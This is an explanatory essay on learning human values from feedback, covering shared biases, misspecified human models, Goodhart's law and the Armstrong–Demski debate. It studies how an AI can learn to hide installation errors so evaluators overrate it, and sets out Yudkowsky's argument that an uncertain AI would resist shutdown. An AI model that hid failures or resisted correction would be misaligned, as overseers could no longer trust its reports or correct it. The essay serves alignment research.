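A systematic error is a mistake that people repeatedly make in the same direction, so more data does not average it out. Suppose answer A is worth more than answer B, but 700 out of 1,000 people choose B because it sounds more confident. Asking another thousand people would not help, because they would tend to favor B for the same reason.

In the two-hypothesis example, B leads by 400 answers, so the odds in favour of B, the wrong hypothesis, are e^(800β) to 1. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 still leaves odds of e²⁰⁰ to 1, and even at β = 0.01 they are 2,981 to 1. If 70% of answers keep favouring B, the AI becomes 99% sure of it after about 6 answers at β = 1, 23 at β = 0.25 and 574 at β = 0.01, so a lower β only gives people more time to notice the problem.

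An error floor doesn't stop the growth either, because it treats each error as independent. The evidence cap does stop it, but the AI still favours the wrong hypothesis. Most of the flipped-label experiments could not have revealed this weakness, because random flips don't consistently favour one wrong hypothesis.

To stay properly unsure, the AI has to consider that many answers may contain the same error. For instance, its observation model could add an unknown bonus b to B in every comparison:

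P(B preferred to A | r, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A) + b)))

From a 70% share for B, the AI can then infer that r(B) − r(A) + b is about 0.85, but not how much of that is the difference in value and how much is the bias b. If B is worth 2 more, b must be −1.15. If A is worth 2 more, b must be 2.85. Suppose the AI's prior for b is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. It then considers the smaller bias about 30 times as likely, and more comparisons of A and B won't push the odds beyond that.

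| What the AI assumes | Odds on the wrong hypothesis, 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 5.5 × 10³⁴ to 1 | 2.7 × 10³⁴⁷ to 1 |
| β = 0.01 | 2.2 to 1 | 2,981 to 1 |
| β = 1, error floor with ε = 0.4 | 216,000 to 1 | 2 × 10⁵³ to 1 |
| β = 1, shared bias with standard deviation 1 | 26 to 1 | 29 to 1 |
| β = 1, shared bias with standard deviation 2 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |

### Mistaking a bias for noise

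Real biases are more complicated than a fixed bonus. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrational people by altering the Bellman equation, which rates an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what can follow. One kind followed the Boltzmann rule. Others overestimated their control over random events, were too optimistic or pessimistic, reacted unevenly to gains and losses, or cared mostly about the most intense moment. The last three gave the future too little weight, each in a different way.

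In a simulation, a robot watched irrational people take up to 30 steps in small random environments and had to infer which of 64 reward functions they had. If it wrongly assumed a person was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. Assuming the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

In one grid world, for example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a more distant one. The robot assumes they considered both, so it concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

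The comparison used only β = 10, so it doesn't show how well a deliberately low β would have worked. At β = 0 the robot would have kept its prior, which was sometimes the better choice. A low enough β would therefore have prevented most of the harm, but the robot would have learned very little.

The robot often did much better than it did under the Boltzmann assumption when it was given the kind of bias but not its strength. It also did better when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, such as planning only a few steps ahead and discounting later rewards too heavily. So a rough model of the right bias may be good enough.

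Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative if the robot knows about it. With enough data, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had at least one setting at which the robot learned more than it could from a perfectly rational person. The exception was the uneven reaction to gains and losses.

A rational person may do the same thing under many different rewards. Someone who always picks the better option will choose A whether it is worth 1 more than B or 3 more. But a person who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 will choose A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so the frequency of their mistakes reveals the size of the gap.

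Chan and colleagues repeated the test with a simulated driver merging into traffic. The driver had one of four possible rewards, which differed in how much they valued speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four rewards led to similar driving, so the robot learned almost nothing about which reward the driver had. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, drivers who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, so the robot could identify them.

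| Steps the driver planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25%, the same as guessing |

The percentages are geometric averages calculated from the published scores. The robot can benefit in this way only if it has a precise model of the bias, which the researchers had because they had programmed the bias themselves. They simulated people partly because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to check the robot's answer.

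### How wrong can the model be?

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much harm a small error in a robot's model of a person can do. Their robot picks the single reward that best fits the person's actions. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is 0 if the model is exactly right and grows the more the model underestimates the probability of what the person does.

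Their worst-case result applies when actions can vary continuously. For any model and any set of observed actions, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, but whose actions lead the robot to infer a reward with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. The person doesn't have to do anything unusual for this to happen, since every observed action is the one they were most likely to take.

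The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions the robot saw. In one example, actions and the reward parameter θ are both numbers between 0 and 1, and a high θ favours actions near 1. The constructed person behaves just as the model predicts unless θ is below 0.001. Below that, they are a billion times more likely to choose from a tiny range around one particular action. If that action is near 1, the robot sees it and infers a high θ, although the true value is almost 0. If the range is narrow enough, the person's overall behaviour still barely differs from the model's predictions.

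Real people are unlikely to behave like this. Hong and colleagues therefore also proved a more encouraging result, which requires the log-probability of every action to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, by at least an amount c. Roughly, once an increase in some reward has made an action less attractive, a further increase can't make it more attractive again. The average error then has a limit:

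average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · KL divergence

Halving the divergence halves this limit. The condition seems natural, but a simple navigation problem violates it. The theorem also assumes that knowing exactly how the person behaves would leave only one possible reward.

The formula helps explain why lowering β is a poor remedy for bias. In the 1,000-answer example, cutting β from 1 to 0.01 makes the model fit people's real choices better, reducing its divergence from them from 0.92 to 0.09. But for a Boltzmann model with two options, c can't be more than β²/4, so the smallest possible value of 2/c rises from 8 to 80,000. If the AI can infer a gap of any size between A and B, its estimate rises from 0.85 in B's favour to 85, which is much further from the truth.

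Hong and colleagues tested their theory on three grid worlds and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, cared too little about the future, misjudged the engines or were still learning to play. In each case, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the robot a series of models of the player, ranging from a nearly perfect player to the trained imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the better the robot inferred where the player was trying to land, with no sudden failures.

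In these tests, the robot had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. Human values involve many more, and the theoretical limits can be too loose to help. Suppose a person can choose among five actions with rewards between −1 and 1, and multiplies rewards by 0.8 for each step of delay, while the robot assumes 0.9. The limit that Hong and colleagues derived for short-sightedness then allows a divergence of 50. A model with that divergence would typically underestimate the probability of the person's actions by a factor of about e⁵⁰.

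A small error in the reward can also matter a lot. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that two reward functions can be almost equal in value and still rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. If policy A scores 0.01 more than policy B under one reward function and 0.01 less under another, the two functions are close, but an AI maximising one will make the opposite choice from an AI maximising the other.

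In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a person's behaviour may depart from each of three standard models before the inferred reward becomes unreliable: perfect rationality, the Boltzmann rule and maximum causal entropy, which assumes that people combine high reward with as much randomness as possible. They compare reward functions by the behaviour they imply, so numerically different functions can count as the same.

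In the 1,000-answer example, a wrong β is harmless if people follow the Boltzmann rule, because it only rescales the rewards and the AI still ranks the options correctly. But if people give confident answers a bonus that the AI doesn't account for, the AI can rank the options in the wrong order.

According to the research agenda, whether learning from behaviour is viable depends on how sensitive the inferred reward is to errors in the model of human behaviour. If the error in the reward is roughly proportional to the error in the model, a plausible account of human irrationality may be enough. If small errors in the model can cause large errors in the reward, researchers should probably give up on the method. Skalse and Abate don't expect anyone to remove misspecification entirely, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

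### Rewarding what looks good

Even rational evaluators can mislead an AI if they see only part of what it did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to have grasped it, so the evaluators rewarded it.

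*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, evaluators form beliefs about what happened from what they can see, then follow the Boltzmann rule based on the reward they expect. If the developer assumes that the evaluators saw everything, the AI learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks to them.

In one example, an AI can try to install software, and the evaluator sees only a log, from which the AI can hide error messages. With simplified numbers, a successful installation is worth 4, a failure with a visible error is worth −3, a hidden failure is worth −4, and not trying is worth 0. Installation succeeds half the time. If the log is empty, the evaluator believes that the AI hid a failure with probability h and didn't try with probability 1 − h.

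| What the AI does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2 − 2h |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −4h |

The AI learns to hide errors if h is below 75%. Changing the assumed β would not alter this.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The AI looks better than the truly best policy would, and evaluators overestimate it more than they would overestimate that policy. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the AI gives up real value so that evaluators will underestimate it less. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work they did last week, leaving no time to plan the next week. An AI might fill a log with unnecessary detail because the evaluator would otherwise suspect it had done nothing.

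At least one of these problems provably occurs whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly optimal and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that what evaluators see is fully determined by what happened. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same problems because it learns from the same comparisons.

If the developer knows what evaluators believe, the AI can allow for those beliefs. But the beliefs can make some distinctions impossible to recover from any amount of feedback. Suppose h is 50% in the software example. From the evaluator's reaction to an empty log, the AI can then learn only that a hidden failure and not trying are worth −2 on average. They could be worth −4 and 0, or they could be worth −10 and 6, in which case the AI would never try to install anything. In Lang and colleagues' version, a successful installation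 also looks the same whether or not the AI was set to hide errors, so a reward function can assign an arbitrarily high value to hidden success and still fit the feedback.

Researchers tested training that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs in four small simulations where they knew those beliefs exactly. It found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary training found it in none. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was consistent with several reward functions. They also proved that when the feedback fits only one reward function, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values.

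Real evaluators don't have a probability in mind for everything that might have happened in a long computer session. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. If the AI knows that evaluators believed the hand grasped the ball, it can attribute their approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball. The ambiguity about what evaluators value disappears if their beliefs vary enough to reveal the value of every combination of features that can occur.

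Their method doesn't require an exact model of the evaluator. A broader model is enough if it can represent every set of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building this broader model from the internal features of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and they don't test the idea.

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether false beliefs about the environment change people's feedback. In a randomised trial, 211 participants helped an elf plan a route past cliffs to a cookie. The researchers told some that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf walk.

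Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles to interrupt a route. The instructions shifted their feedback by about one standard deviation in total. Changes in the perceived danger of the edges accounted for about 55% of this shift among participants who saw a grassy landscape and about a third among those who saw an icy one. The rest may reflect beliefs that a single question didn't capture, or people doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

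If people take a longer route because they wrongly think the ground is slippery, an AI that assumes they know it is stable will conclude that they like long walks. In the trial, there was no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so asking for corrections instead of comparisons may not avoid this problem. However, the trial did not train an AI on the feedback, and real misconceptions may be subtler than the ones it created.

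### Values or irrationality?

An AI might try to avoid these mistakes by inferring people's values and their biases at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour isn't enough to separate the two. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. So even an AI that could predict everything a person would do couldn't tell what they wanted from behaviour alone.

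Simplicity is the usual way to choose between theories that fit equally well. But several absurd explanations are also very simple:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

If a reward R and a planner explain someone's behaviour, so do the opposite reward, −R, and a planner that acts on the negative of whatever reward it is given. The second explanation is hardly more complicated, because it takes no more code to look for the worst option than for the best. If an AI can't rule out any reward, then whatever it does, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

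Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complicated than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is easier to dispute than the rest of their argument, because human behaviour is so complicated that the simplest way to generate it might still involve something like real desires and real biases.

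The argument may also count against simplicity in physics, where few people consider it useless. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and one could put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and have the laws do nothing. But a physicist who only wants to predict events can tolerate a strange division between the two, whereas an AI that acts on the reward needs a reasonable division between values and biases. The problem of the opposite reward also remains even if the reasonable explanation turns out to be simple.

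Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider the problem hopeless. People constantly judge one another's desires and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and suggest giving an AI a small set of them. The Boltzmann rule with a positive β is already one, since it implies that people tend to choose what is better for them. This assumption rules out the opposite reward, but it also misleads the AI in the 1,000-answer example.

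Asking people which of their choices were mistakes would help, but their answers can vary with their culture or even with the order of the questions. Economists face a related problem when they try to infer both people's preferences and their beliefs. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour can't determine both without further restrictions. Beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is known, as when a player gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing.

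### Modelling the error directly

Unlike a generic noise model, a specific model of a bias can overturn a majority. If the AI knows that confident wording gives B a bonus of 2.85, it treats 700 votes out of 1,000 for B as overwhelming evidence for A, because B should have received 992 if it were really worth 2 more than A.

That also makes a wrong model more dangerous. If confident wording has no effect and 88% of people choose B because it is worth 2 more, an AI using the assumed bonus for confident wording will still become almost certain that A is better. A low β would never have reversed a correct majority. Similarly, an AI that assumes everyone procrastinates may conclude that someone cares about a task they just don't want to do.

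Developers therefore need evidence from outside the feedback to justify modelling a particular bias. They could show people pairs of answers with the same content, one worded confidently and the other cautiously. A bonus of 2.85 for confident wording would lead about 95% of them to choose the confident version. This measurement applies to other questions only if the bias is similar there, which isn't guaranteed. When Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to optimistic people on known rewards, the value didn't carry over to new rewards.

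Attempts to learn biases automatically have had limited success. Skalse and Abate cite a 2019 study by Shah and colleagues that tried to learn a model of the person and then the reward, but ran into significant practical difficulties. More modest corrections may be easier. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model to account for how well a person can judge the answers. In a test where people were likely to judge badly, the resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

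Developers can also reduce the error at its source. In the trial with the elf, a few sentences about the ground changed people's feedback substantially, so it may help to tell evaluators what they are missing. Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators question the AI about what happened, although this would require a way to get honest and understandable answers. They also suggest combining cheap evaluations based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on full information.

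An AI can make good use of those few evaluations only if it expects the others to share an error. Suppose that after the 1,000 answers, careful evaluators who aren't swayed by confident wording start choosing A. An AI that gives every answer the same β needs 400 of their votes to get back to even odds, whatever the value of β. The AI that allowed for a shared bias with a standard deviation of 1, and knows that the new evaluators don't have it, favours A after only two of their votes.

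## Whether enough uncertainty makes strong optimisation safe

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, exam results are a fair guide to what students know until the pressure to do well leads some of them to cheat. For an AI, the target is the proxy reward, and a more capable AI can find more ways to raise it without raising the true reward. Researchers disagree about whether an AI can avoid this problem by being uncertain enough about what people want.

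A language model might earn a proxy reward equal to an answer's accuracy plus its length, while the true reward is accuracy minus a fifth of the length. Accuracy can't exceed 1 and length can't exceed 3. If training raises both at the same rate, the true reward climbs to 0.8 when accuracy reaches its limit. After that only length can grow, so the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls to 0.4. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains that the law arises because training follows the proxy until it meets a limit on what is possible, then turns in a direction that may be bad for the true reward.

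Researchers trained simulated agents in small environments with randomly generated true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy grew stronger. The drop was less likely when the two rewards were more alike.

The size of the proxy's rare errors also matters. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), strong optimisation remains useful if extremely good options are more common than extreme errors. If extreme errors are more common, it becomes useless or harmful. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except that it overrates a random 0.1% of options by 100 points. The top 1% of options by proxy have an average true value of 2.4. The top 0.1% are almost all overrated options, so their average true value is about 0.

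### "I am telling you to avoid X"

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann had earlier argued that behaviour alone can't separate values from biases, proposed a way to weaken Goodhart's law. A company that rewards a manager for raising the share price needs a target it can measure. An AI's designers, by contrast, can't define what they want, but they can give the AI their best guess and everything they know about how that guess might be wrong.

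Armstrong's example is a robot that has to cross a grid to reach a flag and loses points for every turn it takes. With no other instructions, it runs over any babies in its path. If the designers add a penalty for that, it steers around the babies and smashes vases instead. If they penalised smashing vases too, the robot would destroy the next thing they had forgotten to mention.

His remedy is to have the robot read "avoid X" as "I am telling you to avoid X". The robot then treats the instruction as evidence from a person with a narrow view of the situation, and the baby as one example of the things people care about. The photos used to train an image classifier are examples in the same way, since the classifier has to recognise dogs that look different from those in the photos.

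The robot then faces six types of object that nobody has mentioned. From other examples that people have labelled, it estimates that people value about one type in six, and value it a tenth as much as a baby. It therefore takes a longer route to avoid some of the objects.

People may also be too confident in their estimates. In Armstrong's example, they first estimate that they value one in twelve types, though in hindsight they value one in three. They revise the estimate to one in nine after the robot has smashed too many things, then settle on one in six after hearing repeatedly that they underestimate. The robot can see that this is still too low, so it uses one in three.

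The made-up numbers in the table show how this changes the route. Each extra step carries a penalty of 1, and smashing an object that people value carries a penalty of 10.

| Share of objects people value | Smash five, no detour | Smash two, 3 extra steps | Smash one, 5 extra steps | Smash none, 9 extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | **4.2** | 4.7 | 5.8 | 9 |
| 1 in 6 | 8.3 | **6.3** | 6.7 | 9 |
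| 1 in 3 | 16.7 | 9.7 | **8.3** | 9 |
| 1 in 2 | 25 | 13 | 10 | **9** |

The lowest expected cost in each row is in bold. The robot still only minimises expected cost, but it becomes more careful because its estimates now include harm to things nobody mentioned. In Lavaland, the robot's belief about lava stayed at whatever prior the designers had chosen. Armstrong's robot bases that prior on similar cases and on people's record of underestimating.

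This works because the robot already tracks the right quantity, the share of objects that people value. Wei Dai, who often writes about AI and philosophy, asked what would happen if the designers were certain that some kind of computation was harmless when it was terrible. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Armstrong replied that the more ambitious part of his proposal, in which the AI discovers kinds of uncertainty that people haven't thought of, was still undeveloped.

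### Demski's reply

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, once argued that Bayesian reasoning overcomes at least one form of Goodhart's law. He withdrew that claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to Armstrong. His first argument is that if optimising a slightly wrong objective is dangerous, optimising an average of several slightly wrong objectives should be dangerous too. The average might be closer to the truth and withstand more optimisation, but it would still fail eventually.

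Averaging gives the AI only a weak reason to hedge. Suppose it considers ten rewards equally probable. One plan scores 5 under all of them, and another scores 7 under nine and −10 under the tenth. The second plan has the higher average, 5.3, so the AI chooses it and accepts a 10% chance of a very bad result.

A reader objected that such an AI would first ask people which reward was right. Demski answered that asking eventually uses up more than it gains, and that the AI may be unable to obtain evidence that separates the remaining candidate rewards. It would then optimise the average of those candidates. The highest averages may well come from situations unlike any that people have given feedback on, because the candidates vary most there.

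Demski also questions the assumption that maximising expected reward is the best an AI can do with its uncertainty. The assumption holds if the AI's probabilities are right. Bayesian guarantees often need only realizability, the weaker assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the AI considers. But the AI is a small part of the world it is trying to model, so its hypotheses are bound to leave things out. People also may not have a single true reward function for it to find.

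Without realizability, the AI's beliefs may never settle, however much evidence it gets. In the two-hypothesis example, if A and B are equally good, both hypotheses are wrong and people choose each option about half the time. After 100 answers, one option will typically lead by about ten answers. With β = 1, the AI then gives odds of about 485 million to 1 in favour of that option. Later answers can reverse the lead and make the AI just as sure of the opposite.

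A broad prior doesn't prevent this, so Demski looks to other safeguards. One is calibration, meaning that the AI's estimates match what happens on average. If options the AI scores above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated AI learns to lower those scores and may prefer an option it scores at 0.98. This corrects the tendency to overrate the options it scores highest. But the AI can learn the correction only from cases it has seen, and strong optimisation tends to produce unfamiliar ones.

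The other safeguard is to optimise less. A quantiliser takes an ordinary set of plans, such as those a person might choose, ranks them by expected reward, and picks one at random from the top few per cent. If one in 10,000 of the plans is disastrous, the chance of disaster is at most one in 1,000 when the AI picks from the top 10%, and at most one in 100 when it picks from the top 1%. These limits hold even if the AI mistakenly ranks every disastrous plan near the top. Demski likes that a quantiliser can safely be more selective when it knows the reward better. This suggests to him that uncertainty justifies only a limited amount of optimisation.

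Karwowski and colleagues turned a similar idea into a stopping rule for training. The designer sets a limit on how much the true reward could differ from the proxy, and training stops when continuing might reduce any reward within that limit. In their experiments, the rule prevented every drop of the kind Goodhart's law predicts, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee does not hold if the true reward lies outside the limit.

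In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy proved a result that also favours limited optimisation. They asked how much information about the true reward a fixed proxy must contain to be safe in the hands of a very capable agent:

information in the proxy ≥ K / p

Here K grows with the number of bits needed to identify one acceptable outcome, and p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If p is tiny, the proxy has to cover a huge number of acceptable outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible. For an agent that maintains a company's software, the researchers suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

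The theorem applies to any fixed reward function that the agent builds from the designer's information, including an average over many candidates. However, it assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. The researchers extended it to groups of outcomes with equal value, but human values may generalise in ways this extension doesn't capture. They also proved that, under mild conditions, even a little information about the true reward can make an agent useful if its optimisation is limited enough. They left open whether an agent could avoid catastrophe by continuing to learn what people want while it acts.

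### Dividing resources between two possible values

Demski's most specific objection is that a broad prior may not be safe even if it gives the true reward a reasonable probability. If that probability is below one half, Demski argued, the true reward may have no influence on the AI's decisions, because the other candidates can together outweigh it.

Armstrong replied that this is right only if the true reward is roughly proportional to the resources devoted to it. But people usually care most about the first units of something, so a world with twice as much friendship but no fun is worse than one with both.

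Suppose an AI gives 60% probability to reward X and 40% to reward Y, which need the same resources. If both rewards are linear, giving X a share s of the resources is worth 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) on average, which is highest when X gets everything. If each reward grows with the square root of its share, the AI maximises 0.6√s + 0.4√(1 − s). It then gives 69% of the resources to X and 31% to Y, and Y reaches 55% of its highest possible value.

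| Situation | Value for Y, if Y has 40% probability | Value for Y, if Y has 10% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rewards, resources can be divided | 0% | 0% |
| Square-root rewards, resources can be divided | 55% | 11% |
| All-or-nothing choice between X and Y | 0% | 0% |
| Linear rewards, AI maximises a weighted product | 40% | 10% |

Armstrong's answer therefore works when the AI can divide the resources between the rewards and accounts for their diminishing returns. If it wrongly treats the rewards as linear, it gives Y no resources. If it can satisfy only one reward, whether returns diminish makes no difference.

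The last row shows an alternative that Demski mentioned. The AI raises each reward to the power of its probability and multiplies the results instead of adding the rewards. It then avoids reducing any candidate's reward to zero whenever it can. Demski expected this rule to have its own problems. One is that it requires the rewards to have meaningful zero points, which choices between options don't reveal.

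Demski was reluctant to rely on assumptions about resources. He gave the example of an AI that assigns equal probability to people wanting paperclips and people wanting staples. It might make an object that serves as both, but if that object takes more than twice as much material as a paperclip or a staple, the AI will do better on average by making only one of the two. He found another argument more promising, though not quite enough: all plausible candidates for what people want have to fit the same human feedback, so they should agree about many things, and it would be hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing another.

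In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) developed the case for diminishing returns using a robot that can stand on a left or a right square. The robot gives 50.1% probability to a reward for each turn on the left and 49.9% to a reward for each turn on the right, so its best policy is to stay on the left forever. Although this looks like a typical Goodhart failure, someone who wanted the robot on the right might have agreed to the policy before knowing the probabilities, because either reward could have turned out more likely and alternating would waste turns in the middle. If each extra turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before, the robot keeps returning to both squares.

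Compromise is also easier when one option serves both rewards fairly well. A third square worth 0.7 under the left reward and 0.5 under the right one has an average value of 0.6, so the robot stays there. But if another square is worth 1.5 under the left reward and −0.1 under the right one, its average is 0.7, so the robot chooses that square despite the harm under the right reward.

Armstrong concluded that people need not worry too much about Goodhart's law under four conditions:

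- The AI averages over the possible rewards instead of choosing the most probable one.
- An ideal reward is among the candidates, and the AI doesn't give it a low probability just because it is complicated.
- The rewards have comparable scales. Otherwise, a reward with 1% probability that can reach 1,000 outweighs one with 99% probability that can only reach 10.
- The AI takes diminishing returns into account.

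Armstrong thought the second condition, which is close to Demski's objection about realizability, was the hardest to ensure. He had agreed with Demski that realizability was necessary. He hoped to meet it by defining the desired reward as the result of a specified process for working out someone's preferences. The correct answer would then be among the candidates by definition, but the problem would become choosing the right process.

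In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong imagined a world with 1,005 variables that people might care about, and argued that maximising expected value can work if the AI accounts for all its knowledge and uncertainty. He later accepted in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that the Goodhart problem always remains if the AI misses some key variables. He cited Stuart Russell's warning that a system whose objective depends on only some variables often pushes the others to extremes.

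### Uncertainty that evidence can't remove

Even if the true reward is among the candidates, an AI won't necessarily stay uncertain. Shah asked how an AI could always be unsure of the true reward when enough evidence can justify almost any degree of confidence. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, he argued that an AI that had learned everything it could would average over its remaining uncertainty and maximise the result, so the problems of maximising a single function would return. Shah added that most researchers see uncertainty as useful for other reasons.

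Armstrong responded to a similar question from Wei Dai by distinguishing uncertainty, which more knowledge can resolve, from what he called fuzziness, which remains even when all the facts are known. In *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*, he imagined simulating someone who has never thought about population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. Researchers introduce the person to the subject in a hundred reasonable ways. In 45 simulations the person ends up wanting to maximise total wellbeing, in 15 average wellbeing, and in 40 some compromise. The researchers then have nothing more to discover about the person's potential opinions, but someone still has to decide how to combine them.

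The decision can change which future the AI prefers. In this example, each view scores two futures from 0 to 1.

| Way of combining the views | First future (total 1.0, average 0.1, compromise 0.8) | Second future (total 0.7, average 0.6, compromise 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the most common view | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Weight by 45, 15 and 40 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Weight all three equally | 0.63 | 0.67 |
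| Use the lowest score | 0.10 | 0.60 |

If losing any one value might be disastrous, Armstrong preferred the fuzzier methods, such as equal weights or a smoothed version of the lowest score. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also rejects the assumption that one precise function describes what a person wants. It recommends allowing incomplete preferences, where a person may have no preference between two options without finding them equally good. The two futures could be such a case, because the three views rank them differently.

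Wei Dai objected that an AI with permanently fuzzy values might waste astronomical amounts of resources on things that people could have valued but don't. Armstrong thought this loss was worth accepting to avoid a worse one, especially if extra resources bring diminishing returns. In the square-root example, dividing the resources loses 17% of the attainable value if X is right, while putting everything into X loses all of it if Y is right. With linear rewards, the same division would lose 31% if X is right.

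Wei Dai's other objection is harder to answer. People may later work out what they value and want to change the AI. An AI that maximises a fixed fuzzy objective would have a reason to stop them, because the change would make it pursue something else. It might even hinder them from working out their values in the first place. Designers would therefore still need to make it corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. Wei Dai argued that the AI's safety would then depend mostly on its corrigibility. Armstrong had said that his proposal was not a design for a corrigible AI.

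### Deferring after learning everything

The off-switch game suggests that uncertainty can itself make an AI defer to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection, in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, is that a capable AI has a better option than letting people shut it down. It can stay on, learn what they know about the true reward, and act on that knowledge.

In his example, an AI starts out with three possible rewards. When it begins to pursue the first, its programmers move towards the shutdown button, so it concludes that the second or third must be right. Suppose the best compromise between the two would score 0.4 whichever is right. People know which is right and could achieve 0.6 themselves after shutting the AI down. Given only these options, the AI prefers shutdown. But it would prefer to avoid shutdown if it could then learn which reward is right and achieve 0.9. It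 can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain.

Making the true reward impossible to learn doesn't solve the problem. The AI defers because it expects people to act in ways that suit the true reward, but if they do, it can also learn about that reward by watching them. If it couldn't learn anything from their behaviour, it would gain nothing by deferring. As Shah also pointed out, the AI folds any uncertainty it can't resolve into a fixed average.

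Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. As long as it is unsure what that colour is, it has a reason to pay attention to people, but no answer they give about the colour will make it question whether to make paperclips.

Ivan Vendrov replied that this is mainly a problem of wrong priors. Yudkowsky's example gives the true reward a probability of zero, which any supporter of the approach would consider a mistake. If the true reward is one of the candidates, and the AI is right that it can achieve 0.9 when people can achieve only 0.6, then shutting the AI down would be bad for people by their own standards. If the AI is mistaken, the problem is its beliefs, and more capable AIs should make fewer mistakes. Vendrov acknowledged that developers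 might favour AIs that act effectively over those that hold accurate beliefs.

A reader of his post pointed out that more intelligence may not correct this kind of mistake. An AI's prior partly determines what it counts as evidence about values, so an AI with a bad prior can reason perfectly and still become sure of the wrong reward. It would expect its plan to achieve 0.9 even if the plan was worth only 0.1 to people. If designers knew how to write a prior that led to the right values, they would have much less need for an off switch.

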